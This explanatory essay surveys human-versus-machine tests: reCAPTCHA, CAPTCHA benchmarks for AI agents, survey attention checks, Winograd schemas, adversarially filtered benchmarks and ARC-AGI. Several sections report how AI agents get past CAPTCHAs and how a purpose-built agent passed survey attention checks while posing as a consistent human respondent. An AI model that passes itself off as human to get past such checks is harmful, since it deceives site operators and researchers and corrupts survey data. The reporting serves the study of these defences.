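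In tests by Plesner and colleagues, reCAPTCHA set an average of 8.4 challenges when the browser had no history and 2.7 when it had a real user's history. In one set-up, it stopped letting their program through after about 20 runs, even though the program recognised pictures as well as before. Scoring visitors on signals such as browser history can therefore still catch a program that can solve the puzzles.

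Google's reCAPTCHA is no longer a CAPTCHA in the 2003 sense, because its security depends partly on information Google keeps secret. Gizmodo noted in 2014 that the company deliberately did not explain its risk analysis. Without public pass rates for people and programs, outsiders cannot tell whether or when programs have overtaken it. Programs could also beat it without any advance in AI.

People with little browsing history, such as those who have just bought a computer or who clear their records for privacy, are also at a disadvantage. Sites can lock them out or fall back on a picture puzzle, and many choose the puzzle. Sivakorn and Gottlieb ran their 500 sessions in fresh browsers for this reason, and they call the fallback the weakest link.

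### Why sites cannot simply make the puzzles harder

Plesner and colleagues write that "a captcha should never lock out humans," by which they mean everyone above a certain age, whatever their language or culture. Hume could replace his hiring test with one that most applicants would do badly on because he was looking for the best, but a site that made its CAPTCHA that hard would lose its customers.

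Existing CAPTCHAs already strain that limit. When Searles and colleagues measured abandonment, 174 of the 574 participants who started left before the end, although they were being paid. Those who had to solve CAPTCHAs while creating an account were 120% more likely to leave than those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. Older participants took longer to solve them. Searles and colleagues found no link between education and solving time, but *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 people using reCAPTCHA v2 in real account creation and password recovery, found that education did have an effect. It concluded that sites should abandon reCAPTCHA v2.

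Asking for more correct answers has the same limit. If people solve 81% of picture grids and a site requires two in a row, only 66% of people pass. A program that solves 85% would pass 72% of the time.

### Puzzles for AI agents

Designers have therefore looked for new tasks that remain easy for people. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 types, in which the solver drags pieces, counts objects or clicks icons in order. People solved 93.3%. Of the nine models tested as browser agents, OpenAI's o3 did best with 40%, and no other model exceeded 25%. Each agent apparently saw one puzzle of each type, so o3 probably solved eight of 20.

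AI models could soon solve some of those types. In February 2026, several of the same researchers reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of a type that asks for a particular animal. Leading models scored 80–90% on "Bingo", in which the solver swaps two cells to complete a row. Liu and colleagues think such puzzles fail because an agent can break them into small steps and check each one.

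Liu and colleagues created 27 new types of CAPTCHA that depend on following movement over time, remembering what is no longer on screen, or dragging things to an exact spot. On a test set of 519 puzzles, the leading agents scored below 10%. One agent failed a jigsaw because it scrolled around and pressed submit without dragging a piece. The low scores partly reflect how the puzzles were selected, since the researchers kept only types that the models they tried did poorly on.

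Liu and colleagues report that people quickly solved nearly all the puzzles they tried, but the human study was too small to show that nearly every visitor to a website could pass.

Liu and colleagues say that even a 50% pass rate for machines is a critical failure and that the rate must be close to zero. By September 2026, the rate was no longer close to zero. In the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), the general-purpose model Seed-2.0-Pro scores 20.4% on the Next-Gen puzzles and 55.6% on Open CaptchaWorld. Differences in harness may explain part of the rise on the Next-Gen set. But a program that solves 20.4% of puzzles has a 68% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, so the puzzles were already a weak barrier after seven months, even though the model remained far behind people.

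*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90% on the plain versions, but only 55.5% when it had to click icons in the right order. It was still the best agent on the harder variants of five types, with 62%. A third version also checked whether the agent's clicks and drags were consistent with a genuine solution. Opus 4.6 scored 23.8% on that version, and the best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%. The results include no human scores, so they don't show how many people would fail the harder variants or the extra check.

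*COGNITION* (2025) found similar weaknesses when it tested seven models on 18 types of CAPTCHA taken from real websites. The models reliably solved those that mainly required recognising something, at a cost and speed similar to a person's. They did much worse when they had to locate something exactly, reason through several spatial steps or compare successive images. Adding precise positions and hidden counting to a puzzle cut leading models' success rate from over 95% to zero. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* finds that changes of viewpoint also still cause errors in every model it covers.

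How long these weaknesses will last depends partly on whether anyone trains a model to overcome them. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 56.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 59.9% on the paper's own set of puzzles. An open model with 32 billion parameters scored 39.3% on the same set, and 84.2% after special training. Designers who test a new CAPTCHA only on general-purpose models will therefore overestimate its security, because people can train a model specifically to solve it.

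### Attention checks in online surveys

Survey researchers pay people to fill in questionnaires online, and some participants click through without reading. An attention check is a question designed to catch them, such as an instruction to choose "strongly disagree" on a particular line. Researchers now use these checks to detect bots as well. A CAPTCHA can also serve as an attention check. Searles and colleagues treated accurate answers to their text CAPTCHAs as evidence that participants were paying attention. They also took the fact that everyone had solved ten CAPTCHAs as a reason to doubt that any were bots, but their own table of bot results undermines that inference.

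An attention check has to be easier than a CAPTCHA, because if it excluded people who read slowly or had little schooling, the survey would no longer represent the population. But a question that any attentive person can answer is usually easy for a language model too.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed how little protection attention checks now give. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that completes surveys without human help, which he calls an autonomous synthetic respondent. According to CloudResearch, a company that sells survey services, the agent kept to one demographic identity, remembered its earlier answers and wrote more simply when playing someone with less education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials, which tested it on instructions, logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths",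 questions meant to expose a machine by inviting it to show abilities that most people lack.

The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2025. It shows that AI had overtaken attention checks by then, but not how long that took, because the checks have no single starting date and most are older than the models that now pass them. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a human.

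A small number of such respondents could distort a survey. If a poll of 1,000 people is evenly split between two candidates, replacing 50 of them with programs that all favour one candidate would give that candidate a lead of 52.5% to 47.5%. The distortion could also be unintentional, because Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) notes that AI agents answer substantive questions differently from people.

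Westwood's critics mostly dispute how common this is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he and others overstate the danger and conflate distinct risks. The journal rejected their reply in May 2026, and they published it themselves. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study whose answer is "not yet". Two of the study's authors work for Prolific, though an outside researcher, Natalia Pinzón, called the work rigorous.

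Human fraud may be a larger problem than bots for now. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a worldwide trade in which people share ways to get into paid surveys and buy and sell worker accounts. Some apparent bots turned out to be people with poor English. Pinzón adds that some human fraudsters use language models, so the two threats overlap.

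Both sides can be right, because Westwood measured what a program can do, while his critics are concerned with how many programs are doing it. But estimating that number requires a method other than the checks his agent passed, because those checks would miss the most capable programs.

The remedies resemble Google's shift from setting puzzles to assessing visitors. Prolific already advertises its participants as "100% human" and ID-checked, but *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes that promise as under growing threat. An identity check makes it harder for one person to run hundreds of accounts, but it does not show whether the account's owner wrote the answers or pasted them from a chatbot. Supervised sessions would show this, but they would remove most of the speed and low cost that drew researchers to online surveys.

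## Winograd schemas and questions filtered to defeat models

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), the computer scientists Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern considered whether something like a CAPTCHA could serve as a general test of machine intelligence, and decided it was too narrow. They imagined a program that learned from an enormous database of distorted digits and read them as well as people do, without showing anything like human thought. Google's network for reading house numbers came close to that description the following year. Levesque and his colleagues instead proposed questions about ordinary English sentences, an idea Levesque had first presented in 2011.

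### One word that changes the answer

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," readers see at once that "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. Such a pair is called a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who used one in his 1972 doctoral thesis. A test gives a program one randomly chosen sentence from each pair and two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

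Because the sentences come in pairs, a program that ignores the changed word, for instance by always choosing the noun nearest to the pronoun, will get one sentence right and the other wrong. Levesque and colleagues argued that word statistics would not help much either. In another of their schemas, Joan thanks Susan for the help she had "given" or "received". The answer depends on which word is used, but the two words appear in very similar contexts. They called such questions "Google-proof", and they excluded pairs that a strong word association would give away, such as one asking whether a racecar or a school bus was going fast.

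They concluded that a program could beat guessing only by working out what was going on, for example by knowing that things fail to fit when they are too big or their container is too small. They thought the most likely way to succeed was to write such knowledge down in a formal language and have the program reason with it. If statistical methods did better, they wrote, "so be it". But they claimed that a program that answered correctly would very probably be doing something we would say shows thinking in people.

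The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disagreed before the test had any entrants. In a February 2011 email to Davis, he predicted that clever engineers would find brute-force techniques for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

### Seven years near chance, then 90%

The only contest took place in July 2016, with a prize of $25,000 for a program that scored at least 90% and came close to human performance. Good schemas are hard to write. Davis managed about three an hour, and many promising first sentences could not be paired naturally with a second. The organisers therefore used a first round of 60 ordinary sentences with ambiguous pronouns, many of them from children's books. The best of six entries scored 58%, and none did well enough to advance to the schemas. The team behind the best entry had added commonsense knowledge to the numerical representations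 of words, a method described in *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems* (2016). Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) tested the contest materials on 21 people, who gave the intended answer 91% of the time, as reported in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*.

Researchers outside the contest worked with 273 published questions. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, collected the results.

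| Year | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | word representations with added knowledge | 52.8% |
| 2018 | web searches for supporting evidence | 57.1% |
| 2018 | several language models combined | 63.8% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, trained on similar questions | 72.2% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| – | people, measured in 2015 | 92.1% |
| – | people, measured in 2019 | 96.5% |

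*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) counts the 57.1% score as the first better than chance. So for about seven years, scores gave almost no sign that models could beat the test, and most of the rise came in the next two years.

The statistical method that worked used a language model to estimate the probability of a whole sentence, rather than counting which words appear together. In one of the 2018 systems, the researchers replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and chose the more probable result. The program compared "because the trophy is too big" with "because the suitcase is too big", each in its full sentence. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the estimate, so pairing the questions does not defeat this method. Later systems added fine-tuning, which is further training on questions of the same kind.

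Measured against the contest's 90% threshold, the schemas lasted between eight and nine years. The 90.1% result was still below both human scores, but only two percentage points below the lower one, or five or six questions out of 273. The designers had wanted to keep the test questions hidden and provide no training examples, but these questions were online and RoBERTa had trained on about 40,000 similar ones.

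### The designers' verdict

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues accept that models have largely overcome the challenge as it was first set. They judge that the schemas were easy for people and easy to score but did not adequately test common sense. The group included Davis and Morgenstern, two of the challenge's designers, and Kocijan, who had produced one of the 2019 results as a graduate student.

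Kocijan and colleagues attribute the failure to the designers' assumption that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, as people seem to. Models trained on vast amounts of text resolved pronouns very well but still made mistakes elsewhere that the researchers regard as failures of common sense. The questions also covered too little. Hardly any concerned what one person believes about another's beliefs, and none required readers to identify something the text had not named, such as who "they" are in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home".

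A sceptic could call this moving the goalposts, since two of the same people had said in 2012 that success would amount to behaviour that shows thinking. Their best defence is that Hofstadter and several others had raised the objection years before any program succeeded. In 2013 a colleague suggested also requiring programs to explain their answers. The designers left this out because they had no clear way to mark explanations. Kocijan and colleagues admit that this may have let programs beat the test sooner, but add that explanations would probably have been hard to grade.

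### How adversarial filtering works

By 2018, other researchers were trying to remove shortcuts automatically. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. One begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano", and the right ending has her nervously setting her fingers on the keys. The right answers were usually real captions, so the hard part was finding wrong ones. When people write wrong answers, they leave artefacts, unintended patterns of length or wording that let a model pick the right answer without understanding the question.

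Zellers and colleagues used adversarial filtering, which builds a test by discarding the items that a chosen model already answers correctly. In SWAG, they discarded wrong endings and kept the question:

1. A language model writes 1,023 different wrong endings for each caption, and the researchers start with nine of them.
2. They split the questions at random, using 80% for training and 20% for testing.
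3. They train a classifier on the first group to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the second group, they look for wrong endings that the classifier scores below the real one. They replace up to two per question with endings from the pool that fool it.
5. They make a new random split, train the classifier again and repeat until its accuracy stops falling.

An invented question shows the effect. The caption is "A man cracks two eggs into a bowl. He …", and the question needs two wrong endings from a pool of four. The scores are the classifier's estimates of how likely each ending is to be the real one.

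| Ending | Source | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| beats them with a fork | real caption | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| puts the eggs on the eggs and the table | machine | 0.10 | discarded |
| is shown again in the kitchen | machine | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| folds them with a hammer | machine | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| pours them into his shoe | machine | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Suppose the question starts with the second and third endings in the table, and the researchers replace one per round. In round 1, the classifier has learned from other questions that machine-written endings are repetitive, so it easily rejects the one with the repeated eggs. The researchers replace it with the hammer ending, which the classifier scores above the real caption. After retraining, the classifier rejects the kitchen ending, and the shoe ending replaces it. The classifier now ranks both wrong endings above the fork, but a person can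 still see that only the fork makes sense.

In SWAG, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Paid workers then checked the questions and removed wrong endings that sounded reasonable. On the finished test, the best model scored 59.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. One researcher scored 85% on a sample of 100 questions, and five workers deciding by majority vote scored 88%.

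### Two months, then four years

SWAG appeared in August 2018. In October, Google researchers released BERT, a language model trained on Wikipedia and books, which scored over 86% on it. That was higher than the single expert's score but about two points below the majority vote. The human test had only 100 questions, so a two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated how BERT had approached human performance on SWAG. Given only the four endings, without the captions, BERT still scored 74.8%. When the captions were kept but the words within each ending were shuffled, its score fell by less than 10 points. With both changes it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had achieved on the intact questions. BERT also needed more than 16,000 training questions to approach human performance, which suggests that it learned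 much of what it used from SWAG itself.

The filter had removed only the patterns that its own classifier could detect. That classifier combined four fairly simple models that relied mainly on style, and the SWAG paper had warned that subtler artefacts probably remained. Zellers and colleagues then repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier. With wrong endings from SWAG's original language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however long the filtering continued. With endings from GPT, a stronger language model made by OpenAI, its accuracy fell below 30%. A filtered test is therefore only sure to be hard for models like the one used as the filter. How long it stays hard depends heavily on how soon a different kind of model arrives, which for SWAG was just after publication.

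HellaSwag, published in May 2019, used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It added passages from the how-to website WikiHow, with wrong endings two sentences long. At that length, GPT made mistakes that people noticed and BERT often missed. BERT scored 47.3%, better than any other model tested, while people scored 95.6%.

The designers also tried to estimate how long the test would last. When they filtered with a smaller version of BERT, the larger version scored 63%, so they judged that a moderately stronger model would not be enough to solve the test. They also plotted existing models' scores against the computation used to train them. Extending the line to human level gave a billion hours on one of the graphics chips of the time, unless algorithms improved. That is more than 100,000 years on a single chip, but about 11 years on 10,000 of them. In March 2023, less than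 four years later, OpenAI reported a score of 95.3% for GPT-4. This does not exactly refute the forecast, which assumed that algorithms would not improve, but the forecast was a poor guide to when a model would catch up.

GPT-4 scored 0.3 points below humans, but the human score came from only 400 questions and is uncertain by more than 0.3 points. Some of GPT-4's remaining errors may also be due to flaws in the test. On the questions based on video captions, people at first chose the official answer only 60% of the time, because many of the machine-written endings sounded just as good. Several rounds of human checking raised this to 94%. The checkers also disliked some of the real endings, so the designers kept only the 25,000 video questions on which people agreed most. A majority of five workers still disagreed with the official answer to about one question in 23, so a model could score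 100% only by agreeing with the answer key where most people do not.

### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues filtered a new set of Winograd schemas. Paid workers wrote 77,000 questions, and other workers removed those that were ambiguous or could be answered by word association, leaving 53,000. The researchers used RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, to turn most of these questions into lists of numbers. They trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of the lists and discarded questions that the classifiers answered correctly at least three-quarters of the time. They repeated this process, removing up to 500 questions each time, until few easy ones remained and the set was down to 12,282.

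In one discarded pair, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks because he found them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. A model can solve this pair by matching the positive word with the toy the monkey loved. The filter kept a pair about two boys who woke at 9:00 and 6:00, one of whom had "less" time to get ready for school in one sentence and "more" in the other. A model can't solve that pair by matching positive words in the same way.

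People scored 94.0% on the finished WinoGrande test, and RoBERTa scored 79.1%. The best score on its public leaderboard had reached 91.2% when Kocijan and colleagues reviewed it. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4, which was given only a few examples first, and 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B. GPT-4 was 6.5 points below people on WinoGrande, but only 0.3 points below them on HellaSwag. Faulty questions may partly explain the larger gap on WinoGrande. Kocijan and colleagues say that its schemas are often flawed and fall well short of Levesque's rules, and some have no clearly correct answer.

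In four of the comparisons below, the best documented score fell just short of the human score. For these, the last column gives the time until a model scored within three points of humans, so the full lag is longer.

| Test | Published | Human comparison | Best documented result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | contest's 90% mark | 90.1%, November 2019 | 8–9 years |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | people, 92.1% | near miss (90.1%), November 2019 | 8–9 years to near miss |
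| SWAG | August 2018 | one expert, 85% | over 86%, October 2018 | 2 months |
| SWAG | August 2018 | majority of five, 88% | near miss (over 86%), October 2018 | 2 months to near miss |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | majority of five, 95.6% | near miss (95.3%), March 2023 | nearly 4 years to near miss |
| WinoGrande | July 2019 | majority of three, 94.0% | near miss (91.2%) by the end of 2022 | at most about 3½ years to near miss |

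The leading models of 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4, so questions of this kind almost certainly no longer separate them from people.

### Artefacts or understanding?

Many researchers responded to these defeats by arguing that the models had exploited artefacts in the tests. SWAG provides the clearest evidence, since a model that can answer without seeing the question is not working out what happens next. The skill also failed to transfer to HellaSwag, where BERT scored only 34.6% after training on SWAG, although both tests ask for the next event and share some of their sources.

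The case is weaker for the original schemas. Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that simple associations could answer 37 of the 273 questions, according to Kocijan and colleagues. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%. To reach 90.1%, RoBERTa must have answered at least 88% of the other 236 correctly. Memorised answers don't fully explain the result either, because another RoBERTa system scored 89.0% in June 2019 on schemas that had never been published.

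Subtler patterns could still have helped the models. Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that the apparent progress came from lax scoring, leftover artefacts and knowledge that had leaked in from the training data. When they changed the form of the task, the training and the scoring to correct for these problems, models performed significantly worse. Kocijan and colleagues cite this work in support of their own view, but note that it covers only models fine-tuned on such questions, not more recent systems trained without them.

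The WinoGrande results could reflect either common sense or artefacts in the data. RoBERTa scored 50.0% when it saw only the words around the blank, so it needed the rest of the sentence to reach 79.1%. Training on WinoGrande also raised its score from 86.4% to 90.6% on COPA, a differently designed test about causes and effects. Sakaguchi and colleagues say the model may have learned some common sense that it could use elsewhere, but they warn that high scores across several tests may instead show how widespread artefacts are.

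GPT-4's scores are harder to explain as the result of learning a test's patterns. BERT needed thousands of SWAG questions to learn that test's patterns, and a model that sees only a few examples has little chance to do the same. However, HellaSwag and WinoGrande had been public for years before GPT-4 came out, so contamination could have raised its scores. HellaSwag's wrong endings were also written by GPT in 2019, and a much better language model may assign them a low probability just as English text, whether or not it can represent the events they describe.

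## The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, tried to design a test on which training on thousands of similar questions would not help. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced 1,000 puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, the usual term for AI with a person's breadth of ability. Successors followed in March 2025 and March 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the design rule for every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

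### Inferring a rule from a few grids

Each puzzle shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid, and the solver must apply that rule to a new input. In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. The invented version below has only one row and shows colours as numbers, which is how language models usually receive the grids. Here 0 is an empty cell, 1 is blue and 2 is red.

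| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | 2 0 0 1 | 0 0 2 1 |
| Second pair | 1 0 0 0 2 | 1 2 0 0 0 |
| New grid | 0 2 0 0 0 1 | ? |

The rule "Move red two cells to the right" fits the first pair but not the second. "Move red towards blue until they touch" fits both, and gives 0 0 0 0 2 1 for the new grid. Real puzzles have up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver also has to decide the size of the output, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Chollet allowed three attempts, which later competitions cut to two.

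### Why Chollet expected novelty to defeat training

Chollet argued that AI researchers were wrong to judge machines by comparing them with people at particular tasks, such as board games, because skill at a known task depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice. With enough of either, developers can bring a machine to any level of skill. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could use the same ability to learn other things, whereas a chess program's skill may reflect only the intelligence of its programmers.

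He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

The puzzles limit how much prior knowledge and practice can help. A solver needs only ideas that children learn very early, such as that objects persist, some numbers are bigger than others and shapes can be symmetrical. It sees about three examples of each rule. Each puzzle has its own rule, so having seen others should help little, and Chollet kept some puzzles private. He wrote the puzzles by hand because a developer might work out the logic of any program that generated them. Hume also relied on novelty to limit the benefit of practice when he wrote the puzzle version of his hiring test.

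Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach the puzzles. He also called his claims highly speculative and warned that 1,000 puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts. He expected public competitions to expose any shortcut quickly.

### Five years on ARC-AGI-1

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored 20% with a brute-force search, which tries sequences of simple operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, until one reproduces all the example outputs. This method works poorly on complicated rules, because 100 operations give a million possible three-step sequences but a trillion six-step ones. Even so, the entries together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by this kind of search. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues later concluded in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that nearly half the test might be solvable with computing power alone.

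Language models did far worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. Over roughly that period, developers scaled up such models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score by any method rose only to about 34%. In June 2024, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a competition called ARC Prize, which offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% under tight limits on computation. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), the best entry had reached 55.5% when the competition closed in November, so nobody won the grand prize.

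On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competition, published *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. It reports the results of two runs by a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles.

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Answers sampled per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens (word fragments) per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
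| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. The costs for o3 are uncertain because OpenAI had not yet set a price. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison (2024) recorded the first published estimate, $6,677 for a lower-compute run on 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize's current table gives ten times as much for the same run. The difference affects whether o3 met the public leaderboard's $10,000 spending cap. At $26 a puzzle, the run that scored 75.7% was well under the cap, but Chollet and colleagues put the cost at about $200 a puzzle, or about $20,000 in total.

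The lag against the average person is five years and one month. *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) tested 1,729 people and estimated their average accuracy at 64.2% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. On the same puzzles, o3 scored 82.8% at its lower compute setting. A system built by Ekin Akyürek's team had come within 1.4 points of the human average in autumn 2024, so leaving out o3 would hardly change the lag.

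Models took longer to match the best people. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes as level with earlier top scores. Models therefore matched these two people within six years and eight months.

### Models that work on the puzzle before answering

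The systems that did well on ARC-AGI-1 relied on test-time compute, and in 2024 they used it in three main ways.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, ran them on the puzzle's examples and kept those that worked. This raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%. Other teams used test-time training, in which the model briefly trains on the puzzle's own examples, and on altered copies of them, before it answers. Chollet and colleagues note that without test-time training, no language model that predicted the output grid directly had scored above 11%.

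OpenAI's o3 instead wrote out long chains of reasoning, and testers could have it produce many answers to the same puzzle. OpenAI had not published the details, but Chollet speculated that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning much as Greenblatt's system searched through programs, with another model judging which look promising. In the two o3 runs, using about 172 times as much computation raised the score by only 12 percentage points. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, finds that systems of similar accuracy can still differ in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

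### ARC-AGI-2: the same format, harder rules

Chollet's group began work on a second version in late 2021, three years before o3, and released it on 24 March 2025. It kept the coloured grids but removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve easily. The new puzzles combine several rules, whereas many of the old ones had a single rule, such as "objects fall down". In one new puzzle, the solver must crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that matches it. In others, each step depends on the result of the last, or a symbol in the grid changes how the rule applies.

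The designers also measured people properly this time, testing 407 members of the public in supervised sessions. They kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so the claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 applies to the group, not to any one person. The figure usually quoted for the average participant is 60%. In a January 2026 revision, Chollet and colleagues give 66% of test grids, or 75% when averaged by puzzle.

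At first the new rules worked as intended. In May 2025, the released version of o3, a different model from the preview, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its medium setting. That autumn, the winners of the year's competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a small model, using test-time training and many machine-made practice puzzles. In February 2026, new systems reached 72.9% and 84.6%. The higher score exceeds every version of the human average, so the lag was about 11 months. By July the best score was 92.5%, and in September OpenAI reported 95.0% for its GPT-6 Astra.

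### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, launched by ARC Prize on 25 March 2026, replaced the still grids with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the aim or what the keys do, so the player must learn both by experimenting, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which only 25 are public. The private ones are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

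Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Again, most of the people who tried a game that "humans can solve" may not have finished it. For each level, the human baseline is the number of actions taken by a middling performer among those who finished, such as the third best of five. To score a model on a level, the designers divide the baseline by the model's number of actions and square the result. Later levels count for more, with weights running from 1 to 5 in a five-level game.

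Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions on each of five levels, and a model takes 20 actions on the first level, 25 on the second and 40 on the third, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 64%, 25%, 0% and 0%. The weighted average is (1 × 100 + 2 × 64 + 3 × 25) ÷ 15, or about 20%, although the model finished three levels. Blind trial and error lowers the score sharply. Testers stop a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, because by then it could score at most 4% on the level.

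Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50%. In a preview competition the previous summer, a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen had scored 12.58% on three hidden games. Those were different games, but the result suggests that a fairly crude search worked on some of them and that the large models were not doing one. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.16%.

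### 62.7% or 99.9%

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) attributed its models' low scores to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its visible replies. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

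Chollet largely accepted the point in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He said testers could use general settings available to all of a company's customers, provided they reported the settings and the cost. He ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

ARC Prize now publishes two kinds of score, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long histories. For example, if a model learns on level 1 that a switch rotates the walls but doesn't write that down, the Standard harness loses the discovery, but the Provider Adapter harness may keep it.

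OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best results on 55 private games as 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, compared with $26,098 for the Standard run. A human tester cost roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Keeping what the model had already worked out, as the Provider Adapter does, mattered more than letting it think longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting turned off, well above its best Standard result with the setting at maximum.

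The Next Web also corrected its own comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%, so the improvement between the two models was large but smaller than it had appeared.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model has saturated ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize agrees that Astra has passed the human baseline, because it needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter. But ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models, and it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in that harness. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it notes that the games are small and predictable, with fixed goals.

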